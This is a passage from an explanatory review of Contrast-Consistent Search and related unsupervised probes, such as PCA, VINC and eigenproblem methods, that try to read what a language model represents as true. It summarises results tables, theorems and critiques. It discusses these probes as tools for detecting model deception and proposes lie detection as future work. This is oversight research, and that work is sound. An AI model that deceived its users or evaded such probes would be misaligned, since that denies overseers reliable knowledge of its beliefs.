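"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" proposed a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" in different groups. If the probe is right, one statement is true and the other is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false sentence, and joining them with "or" makes a true one. The group in which the probe puts the "and" sentence is therefore the false one. This assumes that the model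 evaluates conjunctions correctly and that the probe can read the result.

Burns and colleagues proposed this solution in principle but did not use it in their evaluations. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. But the assumption about the probe may not hold for every model. *CCS on compound sentences*, a forum post based on about 500 evaluations, found that probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to work on compound ones in Llama 2 70B, though there was some transfer in Llama 3 70B.

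*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package for this kind of probing, instead uses Platt scaling, which multiplies the probe's score by one learned number and adds another. A negative multiplier reverses the sign. Platt scaling normally requires labelled examples, but choosing a sign needs only a few. If a probe is right on 71% of questions, a majority vote over eleven labelled questions picks the correct sign about 93% of the time. The labels would have to come from questions people can answer, and the sign would have to stay the same on questions they can't.

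### Two clustering variants

Burns and colleagues also tried two methods that use contrast pairs without the CCS loss. Both start from the difference between the two halves of each pair,

c = φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻).

In the example above, c is (0, 2) for the question about cats and (0, −2) for the sum. If truth is the main thing that still differs within a pair, these differences should form two clusters, one for each correct answer.

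PCA on contrast differences finds the direction along which the differences vary most and splits them at 0 along it. In the example, that direction is the second entry. PCA subtracts the average of its inputs, which here is μ⁺ − μ⁻, so this method doesn't need a separate step to subtract the averages.

High variance has a drawback as a criterion. A network could represent a feature with numbers ten times larger, and later layers could divide by ten, without any effect on its behaviour. PCA would then favour that feature for no good reason. The second variant, bimodal salience search, avoids this by looking for a direction θ that minimises

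L(θ) = [var(θᵀc where θᵀc < 0) + var(θᵀc where θᵀc ≥ 0)] / var(θᵀc).

The bimodal loss is low when the values form two tight groups on either side of 0, whatever their scale. Suppose four pairs have the values −2.1, −1.9, 1.9 and 2.1 along one direction, and −6, −1, 1 and 6 along another. PCA picks the second direction because its variance is higher (18.5, against 4.0 for the first), while the bimodal search picks the first because its loss is lower (0.005, against 0.68 for the second).

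### Accuracy on ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested six models from before 2023, far smaller and weaker than current ones. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders, which process a whole text at once and don't generate text. GPT-J is a decoder, which predicts one token after another, as today's chatbots do. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have both an encoder and a decoder. The ten datasets cover the sentiment of reviews, the topic of a text, whether one sentence implies another, how a story ends, and questions about facts and common sense. The researchers took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from COPA, a small test of cause and effect), trained the probe on 60% of them without labels, and tested it on the other 40%. For each dataset, they averaged the results over eight to thirteen differently worded prompts (nine on average).

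The main comparison was with the models' own zero-shot answers. The researchers gave each model a question without solved examples and took the answer to which it assigned the higher probability. Models often assign one answer a higher probability regardless of the question, so the researchers also shifted the threshold until each answer was chosen half the time. This calibration raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. The encoders don't produce answers in this way, so the researchers trained them to judge whether one sentence implies another and used those judgements. As an upper limit, they trained a logistic regression with labels on the activations of both halves of each pair.

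| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | PCA on contrast differences | Bimodal search | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 77.9% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 60.8% | 61.9% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 67.4% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 80.0% | 89.8% |
| Mean of these five | 67.2% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 83.7% |
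| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 65.3% | 79.0% | 90.5% |

The means exclude T0 because it was trained on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test examples. Its zero-shot accuracy of 90.5% is therefore inflated.

It was not obvious in 2022 that a probe trained without labels would do better than chance, let alone better than the model's own answers. These models' activations contain something that tracks correct answers and is prominent enough to find without labels. CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot.

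Nearly two thirds of CCS's average 4-point gain over calibrated zero-shot comes from T5, and without T5 the gain is under 2 points. On RoBERTa, CCS did worse than the model's own answers. The prompts were also plain questions, and showing solved examples or asking for expert answers might have raised the baseline. CCS's accuracy of 71.2% is far too low for a probe that people would rely on when they can't check the answers. The supervised probe reached 83.7%, which shows that the activations contain information that CCS misses.

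The two clustering variants came within about a point of CCS on average, although neither uses the CCS loss. This suggests that the contrast pairs matter more than the loss.

Later tests gave similarly uneven results. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS on one layer of Llama-2-7b with 30 random starting points per dataset. With activations from the answer token, CCS averaged 99% accuracy on statements about which country a city is in, 93% on Amazon reviews and 87% on film reviews, but 59% on COPA and 54% on a test of whether one text implies another. On another inference dataset it averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across the 30 starts.

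CCS has been particularly difficult to use with decoder-only models. GPT-J had the lowest CCS accuracy in the 2022 experiments. Bashkansky and colleagues investigated the method's poor performance on these models and found ways to improve it. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a forum post based on the original code, recommends UnifiedQA for clean results. For GPT models, it advises against using only the last layer, because probes on earlier layers are less sensitive to input format.

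Newer unsupervised methods have also outperformed CCS. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared CCS with a method called ICM, using the best layer and sign for CCS.

| Benchmark | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 63.0% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca (which of two responses is better) | 53.0% | 68.0% |

### Transfer and small training sets

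A probe could do well on one dataset by picking up something specific to it, such as which of two labels is more often correct. Burns and colleagues therefore trained CCS on each dataset and tested it on all the others, including ones with different answer words. It usually did about as well as a probe trained on the test dataset. Training on Amazon reviews gave an average transfer accuracy of 71.8%, slightly above the 71.2% without transfer. They suggest that the direction is easier to find in easy tasks like classifying reviews because correct and incorrect answers differ especially clearly there.

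The researchers conclude that models may have a representation related to truth that does not depend on the task, and that CCS may approximately find it. The transfer results rule out most explanations that depend on a single dataset, but they can't rule out another feature that correlates with correct answers in all ten, such as whether most people would give that answer. The transfer also involved some adaptation, because the researchers computed the averages μ⁺ and μ⁻ separately for each test dataset. Applying the probe to a new task therefore requires unlabelled contrast pairs from that task.

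In another experiment, the researchers trained CCS on 1, 2, 4 or more contrast pairs, drawing 32 samples of each size. More pairs helped, but a few were often enough, and sometimes one was, though results with one pair varied widely between datasets. "One pair" counts only the data used to fit the probe, because subtracting a single pair's own averages would leave only zeros. The researchers also used the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy for each model and dataset, which can't be identified without labels. With these qualifications, the experiment supports their claim that the direction is easy to find, but a direction can be easy to find because it is salient, whether or not it represents truth.

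### Prompts that mislead the model

To test whether CCS still works when a model's output is wrong, Burns and colleagues put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that people in the United States live for 10 years, that telescopes work using beams from the eye, and that the square root of a banana is 42. Language models tend to continue a text in the same style, so they expected the model to answer the next question wrongly too, even if it internally represented the right answer.

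UnifiedQA gave the hoped-for result. The accuracy of the model's own calibrated answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The supervised probe also stayed accurate, at 90.1% compared with 89.8%, so the information was still in the activations. The other models showed a different pattern.

| Model | Change in output accuracy (points) | Change in CCS accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
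| RoBERTa | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| DeBERTa | −0.8 | −3.1 |
| GPT-J | +3.2 | −0.5 |
| T5 | −2.8 | +1.7 |
| UnifiedQA | −9.5 | +1.7 |
| T0 | −2.3 | −2.6 |

The prefix barely misled five of the six models, and GPT-J and RoBERTa became slightly more accurate with it. A misleading prompt can test a probe's robustness only if it misleads the model, so the evidence that CCS is robust comes entirely from UnifiedQA. In four of the six models, the accuracy of the model's output held up slightly better than that of CCS.

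It is also unclear whether UnifiedQA did worse because the prefix misled it. Burns and colleagues report that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the model may have done worse because the prompt was unusual, not because it imitated false answers. When UnifiedQA classified film reviews without the prefix, it rated "positive" and "negative" as the most likely tokens. With the prefix, most of the likely tokens were irrelevant to sentiment, and many were numbers, like several of the answers in the prefix. Burns and colleagues regard this as some evidence of imitation. But a model that answers a question about a film review with a number seems to be mishandling the format, which is different from representing the review as positive and outputting "negative".

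The choice of activations also matters. UnifiedQA has an encoder and a decoder, and the 83.8% comes from the encoder. With decoder activations, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the model's answers. Burns and colleagues take this to mean that earlier layers are less tied to the output, which CCS can exploit. That is plausible, but the two versions also differ in their input. For the encoder version, the researchers gave the encoder both the question and a proposed answer and ignored the decoder. For the decoder version, they gave the encoder only the question and gave the decoder the answer. The robust result therefore comes from a different computation than the one UnifiedQA normally uses to answer questions. Someone who didn't know the correct answers would also have to decide which version to trust. The researchers chose the one with the generally lower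 unsupervised loss, which worked here.

Another experiment gives clearer evidence that CCS can find information in a model's activations that its output doesn't express. The researchers used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. If no word is missing, this model mostly reproduces its input, so its output contains little about the sentiment of a review. They also put the word "positive" or "negative" before the review instead of at the end. CCS on the last token still classified 93.7% of Amazon reviews correctly, compared with 71.6% for a method that used the model's output at the same position. However, the experiment covers only the sentiment of reviews, and it doesn't test whether CCS works when the model's output is false.

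### What accuracy measures

All these scores measure whether CCS's answers match the dataset labels, which is different from whether they match what the model believes. If a model believes something false, a probe that recovers its beliefs perfectly will get that question wrong, while a probe that misreports the belief can be marked correct. The scores show how well CCS recovers beliefs only if the model's beliefs match the labels, and the experiments have no independent way to check this.

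High accuracy on reviews and news topics may also be weak evidence of accuracy on the questions that matter most for safety, such as whether a model intends to deceive its users. No dataset contains reliable answers to such questions, and a feature that tracks the sentiment of a review might not track the truth of a statement about the model itself.

Burns and colleagues note that CCS can work only if some direction in the activations separates true inputs from false ones. The model must be able to evaluate whether an input is true, and must actually do so while processing it. They say it isn't clear when these conditions hold. They also acknowledge that the method covers only questions with two clear-cut answers, that its probabilities need better calibration, and that its accuracy remains well below that of the supervised probe.

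They did not test CCS on a model that lies, because they knew of no existing set-up for this. They suggest lie detection as a stress test for future work, and add that the method may need changes to ensure it recovers whether an input is true rather than what the model says about it.

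## Why the method works: contrast pairs, random directions and the loss

CCS combines contrast pairs with a loss that rewards confident and opposite values, and either could account for its accuracy. Several researchers have tried to separate their effects by keeping the pairs and changing the loss, or by skipping the training. In most of these tests the pairs mattered more.

### What PCA on contrast differences rewards

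Burns and colleagues found that PCA on contrast differences came within two points of CCS on average. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, showed that PCA rewards nearly the same things as CCS, even though its objective doesn't involve probabilities or negation, which helps explain the similar results.

For a direction w, let s⁺ = wᵀφ̃(x⁺) and s⁻ = wᵀφ̃(x⁻) be the scores of the two halves of a pair. PCA on contrast differences looks for the w of length 1 that maximises

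Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻) − 2Cov(s⁺, s⁻).

Subtracting the averages gives both scores a mean of 0, so each variance is the average squared score and the covariance is the average of the product s⁺s⁻. The variances are large when scores lie far from 0, which resembles confidence. The last term is positive when a pair's two scores tend to have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. The table shows four possible directions, each with its scores for the same two contrast pairs.

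| Direction | Scores (s⁺, s⁻) of the two pairs | Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻) | −2Cov(s⁺, s⁻) | Var(s⁺ − s⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −2) and (−2, 2) | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| B | (2, 2) and (−2, −2) | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| C | (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | (6, 0) and (−6, 0) | 36 | 0 | 36 |

PCA ranks A above B because A gives the two halves opposite values, and above C because A's scores are larger. But it ranks D highest of all four, even though D always scores the "no" texts 0, because high variance can outweigh consistency. CCS would rank A above D. If the probe uses these scores directly, with b = 0, its average loss is 0.01 for A and 0.37 for D.

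The two methods can therefore give different results, and on one model, T0, CCS was much more accurate than PCA. But the bimodal search did about as well as CCS there without using the CCS loss, so the loss wasn't necessary even on T0.

### Predictions from differences

CCS answers "yes" when its averaged prediction is above 0.5, which happens exactly when p⁺ > p⁻. The function σ always increases with its input, and the offset b is the same for both halves. As Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, point out, the condition therefore reduces to

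θᵀ(φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) > 0.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two activations, so a CCS probe can answer every question correctly even if it can't separate true texts from false ones. Suppose four pairs have these scores.

| Correct answer | s⁺ | s⁻ | s⁺ − s⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| yes | −3 | −5 | 2 |
| no | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| no | −5 | −3 | −2 |

The sign of the difference gives the right answer for all four questions. But the true texts score 5, −3, 5 and −3, while the false ones score 3, −5, 3 and −5, so no threshold classifies more than six of the eight texts correctly. Fry and colleagues found a similar pattern in T5-base on BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions. The boundary where CCS outputs 0.5 did not cleanly separate true texts from false ones.

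CCS is therefore better described as a way to choose between two answers than as a test of whether a single statement is true. EleutherAI also found that CCS often performed well only when the score for one half of the contrast pair was subtracted from the score for the other.

Fry and colleagues trained CCS separately on UnifiedQA's encoder and decoder and tested both probes on BoolQ. The encoder probe gave more confident outputs but was right only 52.3% of the time, while the decoder probe was right 97.8% of the time. This is one reason to be wary of reading p as a probability, and they recommend abandoning that interpretation.

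*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports a related problem with the loss. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every text has a CCS loss of 0.4² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.2. Trained probes sometimes had a higher loss than this on test data, and they often rated both halves of a pair as true, or both as false. A probe can still classify such a pair correctly. If p⁺ = 0.99 and p⁻ = 0.9, the loss is 1.6, but the averaged prediction is 0.545, which is still a "yes". One of the researchers behind CCS replied in the comments that accuracy matters more than loss. The researcher added that the gap between training and test data is less important for an unsupervised method, because the questions of interest can always go into the training set.

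### Random directions

CCS needs a harder baseline than the 50% accuracy of guessing. The same forum post tested untrained linear probes with random weights on UnifiedQA (11 billion parameters) and GPT-J. It used only datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. As with CCS, the test labels determined which side of each probe meant "true". On some easy datasets, the random probes averaged 75%.

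A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each contrast difference is the sum of a truth component, which is +m or −m along one direction, and random noise spread evenly over very many other directions, with total variance N. A random direction picks up a little of the truth component and a little of the noise. If the better sign is always chosen, the average accuracy of random directions is

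½ + arctan(m/√N)/π.

Random probes average exactly 75% accuracy when truth accounts for half of the total variance (m² = N), and about 60% when it accounts for a tenth. They therefore do well when truth, or something correlated with it, is a large part of what differs between the two halves of a contrast pair. Using contrast pairs and subtracting the averages creates this condition before any training begins.

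In the comments, the CCS researcher agreed that future work should use the random baseline, but objected to the post's claim that CCS does not beat it "by a huge margin", because going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate to a fifth. The researcher also doubted that random directions would do as well on most models and datasets.

Results from Fry and colleagues support that doubt, but they don't favour CCS either. Across five datasets and three models, random directions averaged 63.9% and CCS 71.1%. On GPT-Neo, a decoder-only model, random directions did slightly better than CCS (56.0% against 55.1%). On BoolQ with UnifiedQA's encoder, random directions again did better on average (60.5% against 52.3%). Training can therefore move a probe away from the truth if another feature satisfies the loss better.

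### Many accurate directions

CCS finds one of many directions that work. In another experiment, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, with one probe for all datasets, accuracy was 92% for the first direction and 91% for the second, and fell only slightly over twenty directions. But without this requirement, runs from different random starts found roughly the same direction on datasets where CCS was accurate.

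Directions at right angles can carry the same information. Suppose every true text has the activation (1, 1, 1) and every false text has (−1, −1, −1). The three coordinate axes are at right angles to each other, but the entry along any one of them is enough to classify every text correctly.

The post concludes that there are many truth-like features and that picking out the model's beliefs would take at least 20 more bits of information. The CCS researcher disagreed, arguing that many boundaries can fit between two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space, and that directions that sort statements the same way are equivalent for practical purposes.

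Accuracy alone can't settle this, because two probes that are right on 92% and 91% of questions might disagree on anywhere from 1% to 17% of them. The disagreement could be much larger on questions that people can't answer, and neither side had measured it.

In a further experiment, the post's author took the difference between the average true and average false activations, and removed the component along it from every activation. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50%. Removing the direction that CCS had found lowered accuracy by only one point.

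The CCS researcher took this as evidence that there is just one truth-like feature. Another commenter showed with artificial data that removing the difference in averages can have the same effect even when two independent features predict the labels. Suppose one feature tracks what is true and another tracks what most people believe. Each matches the labels 90% of the time, with independent errors, so the two disagree on 18% of statements. Removing the difference in averages leaves only the contrast between the two features, which contains no information about the labels, so accuracy falls to chance.

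The phrase "the truth direction" is therefore misleading. The direction that classifies statements best may not be the one whose removal makes classification impossible, and the model may not use either. There is better evidence that CCS finds something shared between tasks. In the post's experiments, a single probe trained on all datasets did about as well as separate probes. Burns and colleagues also got 71.5% accuracy with joint training and 71.2% with separate probes.

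### Changing the loss

Fry and colleagues replaced the CCS loss with a simpler one to find out what CCS optimises. For a direction of length 1, let σ_d² be the average of (s⁺ − s⁻)² and σ_m² the average of (s⁺ + s⁻)². The first is large when the halves are far apart, and the second is 0 when they are always exactly opposite. The midpoint-displacement (MD) loss is

L_MD = −(1 − λ)σ_d² + λσ_m²,

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, minimising it is the same as PCA on contrast differences. In the first table, that selects D, with a loss of −36 against −16 for A. With λ = 0.9, A has a loss of −1.6 and D has 28.8, so the choice reverses.

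CCS tends to keep σ_m² small because σ is nearly flat for large inputs. Scores of 1 and −1 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Scores of 8 and 6 are just as far apart, but both give probabilities above 0.99, so the consistency loss is high.

In the experiments, the MD loss gave directions closest to those of CCS when λ was at least 0.9, with an average cosine similarity of 0.63 (1 means identical and 0 means at right angles). That is high, given that CCS directions from different runs had an average similarity of only 0.78 with each other. PCA and CCS are similarly accurate, but the average similarity between their directions was only 0.17.

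Fry and colleagues also chose λ for the highest accuracy on labelled training data.

| Activations | CCS | PCA on contrast differences | MD, best λ | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 68.6% | 73.8% | 74.1% | 88.4% |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 83.1% | 75.3% | 81.8% | 91.4% |
| DeBERTa | 77.4% | 86.1% | 87.4% | 91.4% |
| GPT-Neo | 55.1% | 57.4% | 59.0% | 75.8% |
| Average | 71.1% | 73.1% | 75.6% | 86.7% |

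The MD loss averaged 4.5 points higher accuracy than CCS, but about four fifths of that gain came from three of the twenty combinations of activations and dataset. In all three, the best λ was 0, which makes the method equivalent to PCA. CCS did better on UnifiedQA's decoder, and on Amazon reviews it reached 94.0% compared with 76.8% for PCA. No loss was best in every case, and choosing λ required labels, which an unsupervised method is supposed to do without. Fry and colleagues conclude that CCS succeeds mainly because of its contrast pairs.

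### Adding paraphrases and labels

If several losses work about equally well, adding more of truth's properties might narrow the search. In spring 2023, a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere tried this with a method called VINC (variance, invariance, negative covariance). The new property is that paraphrases should get the same score. If "cats are mammals" scores high, "every cat is a mammal" should too. A later version, VINC-S, can also use labelled examples. It looks for the direction w of length 1 that maximises

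wᵀ(αA_var + βA_inv + γA_cov + δA_sup)w.

Each A is a square matrix computed from the activations, and α, β, γ and δ are weights that the researcher chooses.

| Term | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Variance, A_var | High variance of the scores within the "yes" texts and within the "no" texts |
| Invariance, A_inv | Low variance between paraphrases of the same text |
| Negative covariance, A_cov | Opposite scores for a statement and its negation |
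| Supervision, A_sup | A large gap between the average true and the average false text |

The variance and covariance terms come from PCA on contrast differences, applied to averages over paraphrases. When α = γ and the other weights are 0, the method is PCA on the contrast differences between these averages. With only the supervision term, it returns the direction from the average false activation to the average true one.

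The maximum has a closed-form solution. If A is the weighted sum of the four matrices, an eigenvector of A is a direction w that A only scales or reverses, so that Aw = μw, where μ is its eigenvalue. For an eigenvector of length 1, wᵀAw equals μ, and the largest value of the objective is the largest eigenvalue. A computer can find the corresponding eigenvector directly, without gradient descent from random starting points. Laurito and colleagues use VINC as the default probe in their software and note that it trains faster than CCS.

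But VINC-S did not solve the problem it was designed for. EleutherAI trained it on easy questions that a model answered truthfully, then tested it on harder questions that the same model had been fine-tuned to answer wrongly. Averaged over all layers, the best settings had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the supervision term alone and 0.611 for PCA. The best settings all included variance, which the team had initially suspected would be useless because there was no principled reason to include it. They all left out negative covariance, the term that corresponds to consistency between a statement and its negation, which lowered the results overall. Paraphrase invariance helped slightly at best.

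EleutherAI describes the empirical side of the project as "largely unsuccessful". The differences are small, and the contrast pairs are unlike what these models saw in fine-tuning, so the test is limited evidence about negation in general.

### Contrastive eigenproblems

Schouten and Bloem arrived at a similar closed-form solution in 2025 by asking why CCS needs its confidence loss. Dropping the consistency loss lowered CCS's average accuracy on the statements about cities and countries from 99% to 98%, while dropping the confidence loss lowered it to 70%.

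One proposed explanation is that a direction can look consistent merely because the activations hardly vary along it. Suppose one pair scores (0.01, 0.01) and another (−0.01, −0.01). The two halves of each pair get the same score, whereas CCS is meant to find directions that give them opposite scores. But the consistency loss is only about 0.00003, because all the probabilities are close to 0.5. The confidence loss steers the probe away from such directions and towards those with high variance. In tests on film reviews, probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations.

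Schouten and Bloem argue that a probe should instead maximise consistency relative to the variance along its direction. They propose two ways to do this. Difference-relative contrast (DRC) subtracts the variance of the two halves from the variance of their difference:

Var(s⁺ − s⁻) − [Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻)] = −2Cov(s⁺, s⁻).

Ratio-relative contrast (RRC) divides them:

Var(s⁺ − s⁻) / [Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻)].

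The directions from the first table show how the criteria differ.

| Direction | PCA | DRC | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: large, opposite scores | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| B: large, equal scores | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| C: small, opposite scores | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| D: only one half varies | 36 | 0 | 1 |

DRC keeps only the covariance term of PCA's objective, so it picks A instead of D. RRC ignores scale and rates A and C equally. Both have closed-form solutions. If the matrices X⁺ and X⁻ contain the centred activations of the "yes" and "no" texts, with one pair per row, DRC solves

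−(X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺)w = μw

and takes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

Schouten and Bloem compared these methods with 30 runs of CCS on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. They took activations either from the answer or from the full stop after it. The table shows accuracies in per cent on some of the datasets. SNLI and RTE test whether one text implies another.

| Dataset and token | CCS: lowest, median, highest | PCA | DRC | RRC |
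|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, answer | 99, 99, 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities, full stop | 98, 98, 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 92, 93, 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| SNLI, answer | 49, 86, 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA, answer | 51, 55, 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE, answer | 46, 50, 61 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

DRC and RRC match CCS where CCS is reliable, and usually score between its worst and best runs where its result depends on the starting point. PCA's first component fails on cities and Amazon reviews at the full stop, although its second reaches 97% and 92% there. Something else varies more than truth at that token, as in direction D.

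These results favour the covariance term, but it lowered accuracy in EleutherAI's tests. The two studies measured different things. Schouten and Bloem trained and tested on the same kind of question at one layer, whereas EleutherAI tested transfer across all layers to harder questions that the model answered wrongly.

The closed-form solution returns a set of directions, each with an eigenvalue. If the halves of the pairs differ consistently in only one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the others. It was for Amazon reviews, but two eigenvalues stood out for COPA, and those for SNLI were more evenly spread. The eigenvalues were more evenly spread on the datasets where CCS was unreliable, so Schouten and Bloem attribute much of its instability to pairs that don't isolate a single feature.

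The method also extends from one yes-no feature to several at once. Schouten and Bloem wrote four versions of each statement about a city, with the right or wrong country, and with or without "not". They formed all six pairs from each group of four and solved one eigenproblem for all of them. The first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second showed whether the statement without "not" would be true, and the third showed whether "not" was present. Each feature still has only two values, so the method does not cover questions with many possible answers.

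A closed-form solution removes the dependence on random starting points, but it doesn't resolve the sign ambiguity or determine which direction represents truth. In COPA, a model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores on DRC's first direction and found that it tracked sentiment. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the unpleasant option that the guests went hungry scored 3.2, and the pleasant option that they were gracious scored −2.3. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run.

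The labels showed that the second direction was the useful one. Without them, a researcher could choose between the two directions only by reading examples and guessing what each one tracks. Reading examples works for sentiment, which people recognise easily, but it would help less if the competing feature were what a human questioner would believe.

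## When the probe finds a different feature: random words and a character's opinion

COPA's sentiment feature was unintended, and Schouten and Bloem noticed it only by reading examples. In the earlier *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind added competing features on purpose. They first proved that the CCS loss does not favour truth over other yes-no properties of a question, then inserted random words or a character's opinion into the prompts. CCS, PCA on contrast differences and a simple clustering method often detected these additions instead of the correct answer.

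### Any yes-no property can satisfy the loss

Let h be any property that is either 1 or 0 for each question, such as whether the question contains a number. Theorem 1 concerns the probe that outputs

p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h.

Substituting these values into the two terms of the loss gives

L_consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0,

L_confidence = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0.

The second line holds because, for every question, either h or 1 − h is 0. The total loss is therefore 0, the lowest possible value. The averaged prediction is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h, so the probe answers "yes" to exactly the questions that have the property. The table shows this for "contains a number".

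| Question | Correct answer | h | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Are cats reptiles? | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | no | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The probe is perfectly confident and consistent, but it gets only half of the answers right, whichever sign we choose. The consistency condition relates only the two halves of each pair, not the answers to different questions, so each of the 2ⁿ ways to assign "yes" and "no" to n questions has a probe with a loss of 0.

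Theorem 2 extends the result to imperfect probes. For any probe and any yes-no property g, there is another probe with the same loss whose answers match g. This new probe keeps the original outputs wherever the original answer already matches g, and otherwise replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the averaged prediction from 0.85 to 0.15.

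Because the original confidence loss is asymmetric, it falls from 0.04 to 0.01 here. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prove Theorem 2 for the symmetric version, which they also use in their experiments. Schouten and Bloem later used the symmetric version too.

Both theorems are about probes that can output anything, whereas CCS trains a linear probe on activations, so they don't show that a linear probe can express a given property or that training would find it. They also don't directly contradict Burns and colleagues' claim that few features in a language model satisfy the relation, because that claim isn't about all possible functions. But they show that the loss alone gives no reason to expect CCS to find truth. The probe it finds depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument that any of these makes CCS more likely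 to find truth.

Requiring a probe to be linear hardly restricts it when the training set is small. If an activation has more entries than there are training texts, some linear probe can usually fit any assignment of the two answers to those texts, as long as both answers appear. A probe that fits an arbitrary assignment would fail on new questions. A probe can sort new questions by whether they contain a number only if the activations represent that property in a form that a linear probe can use.

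### How a shared word can separate the two halves

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added the same random word to both halves of a contrast pair. It is puzzling that a probe could find this word, because a feature that is equal in both halves cancels when one half is subtracted from the other. Such a feature also gives p⁺ = p⁻, which violates consistency unless both are 0.5.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* offers an explanation based on combined features. Suppose each text contains a film review and ends with "positive" or "negative", followed by "Banana" or "Shed". Three numbers describe it:

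- a is 1 if the label is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative".
- w is 1 if the word is "Banana" and −1 if it is "Shed".
- s is 1 if the review really is positive and −1 if it is negative.

Suppose the activation has four entries, *a*, *w*, *aw* and *as*. The product *as* is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. The product *aw* is 1 for "positive. Banana" and "negative. Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. Suppose also that the two words are equally common, the two sentiments are equally common, and the word is unrelated to the sentiment.

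| | a | w | aw | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" half | 1 | w | w | s |
| "Negative" half | −1 | w | −w | −s |
| "Positive" half minus its average | 0 | w | w | s |
| "Negative" half minus its average | 0 | w | −w | −s |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 2w | 2s |

The label and the word disappear from the difference, but aw remains. It has opposite values in the two halves, as the CCS loss requires, and its sign in the difference depends only on the word. A probe along aw has the same loss as an equally long probe along as, but it sorts the reviews by their random word instead of their sentiment. If the activations vary more along aw than along as, PCA will return aw.

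Products like these correspond to "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. *Cluster-norm* cites experiments by Sam Marks (2024) as evidence that models represent XORs of arbitrary features, even seemingly useless ones like "positive" XOR "Banana". In the discussion of Marks's post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one commenter points out that truth in a contrast pair is itself an XOR, since it depends on both the question and the answer appended to it. Researchers therefore can't remove every product that involves the label without also removing truth. The commenter expects "basic" features to be more salient than "derived" ones, in which case CCS would work if models treat truth as a basic feature.

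### Banana and Shed

Farquhar and colleagues used three models from 2022 or earlier: Chinchilla (a decoder with 70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion), and T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5 trained to follow instructions). The data were film reviews, BoolQ, and DBpedia (short texts to classify by topic). They tested CCS, PCA on contrast differences, and k-means, which splits the differences into two groups so that each difference lies close to its group's average. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept the CCS run with the lowest loss.

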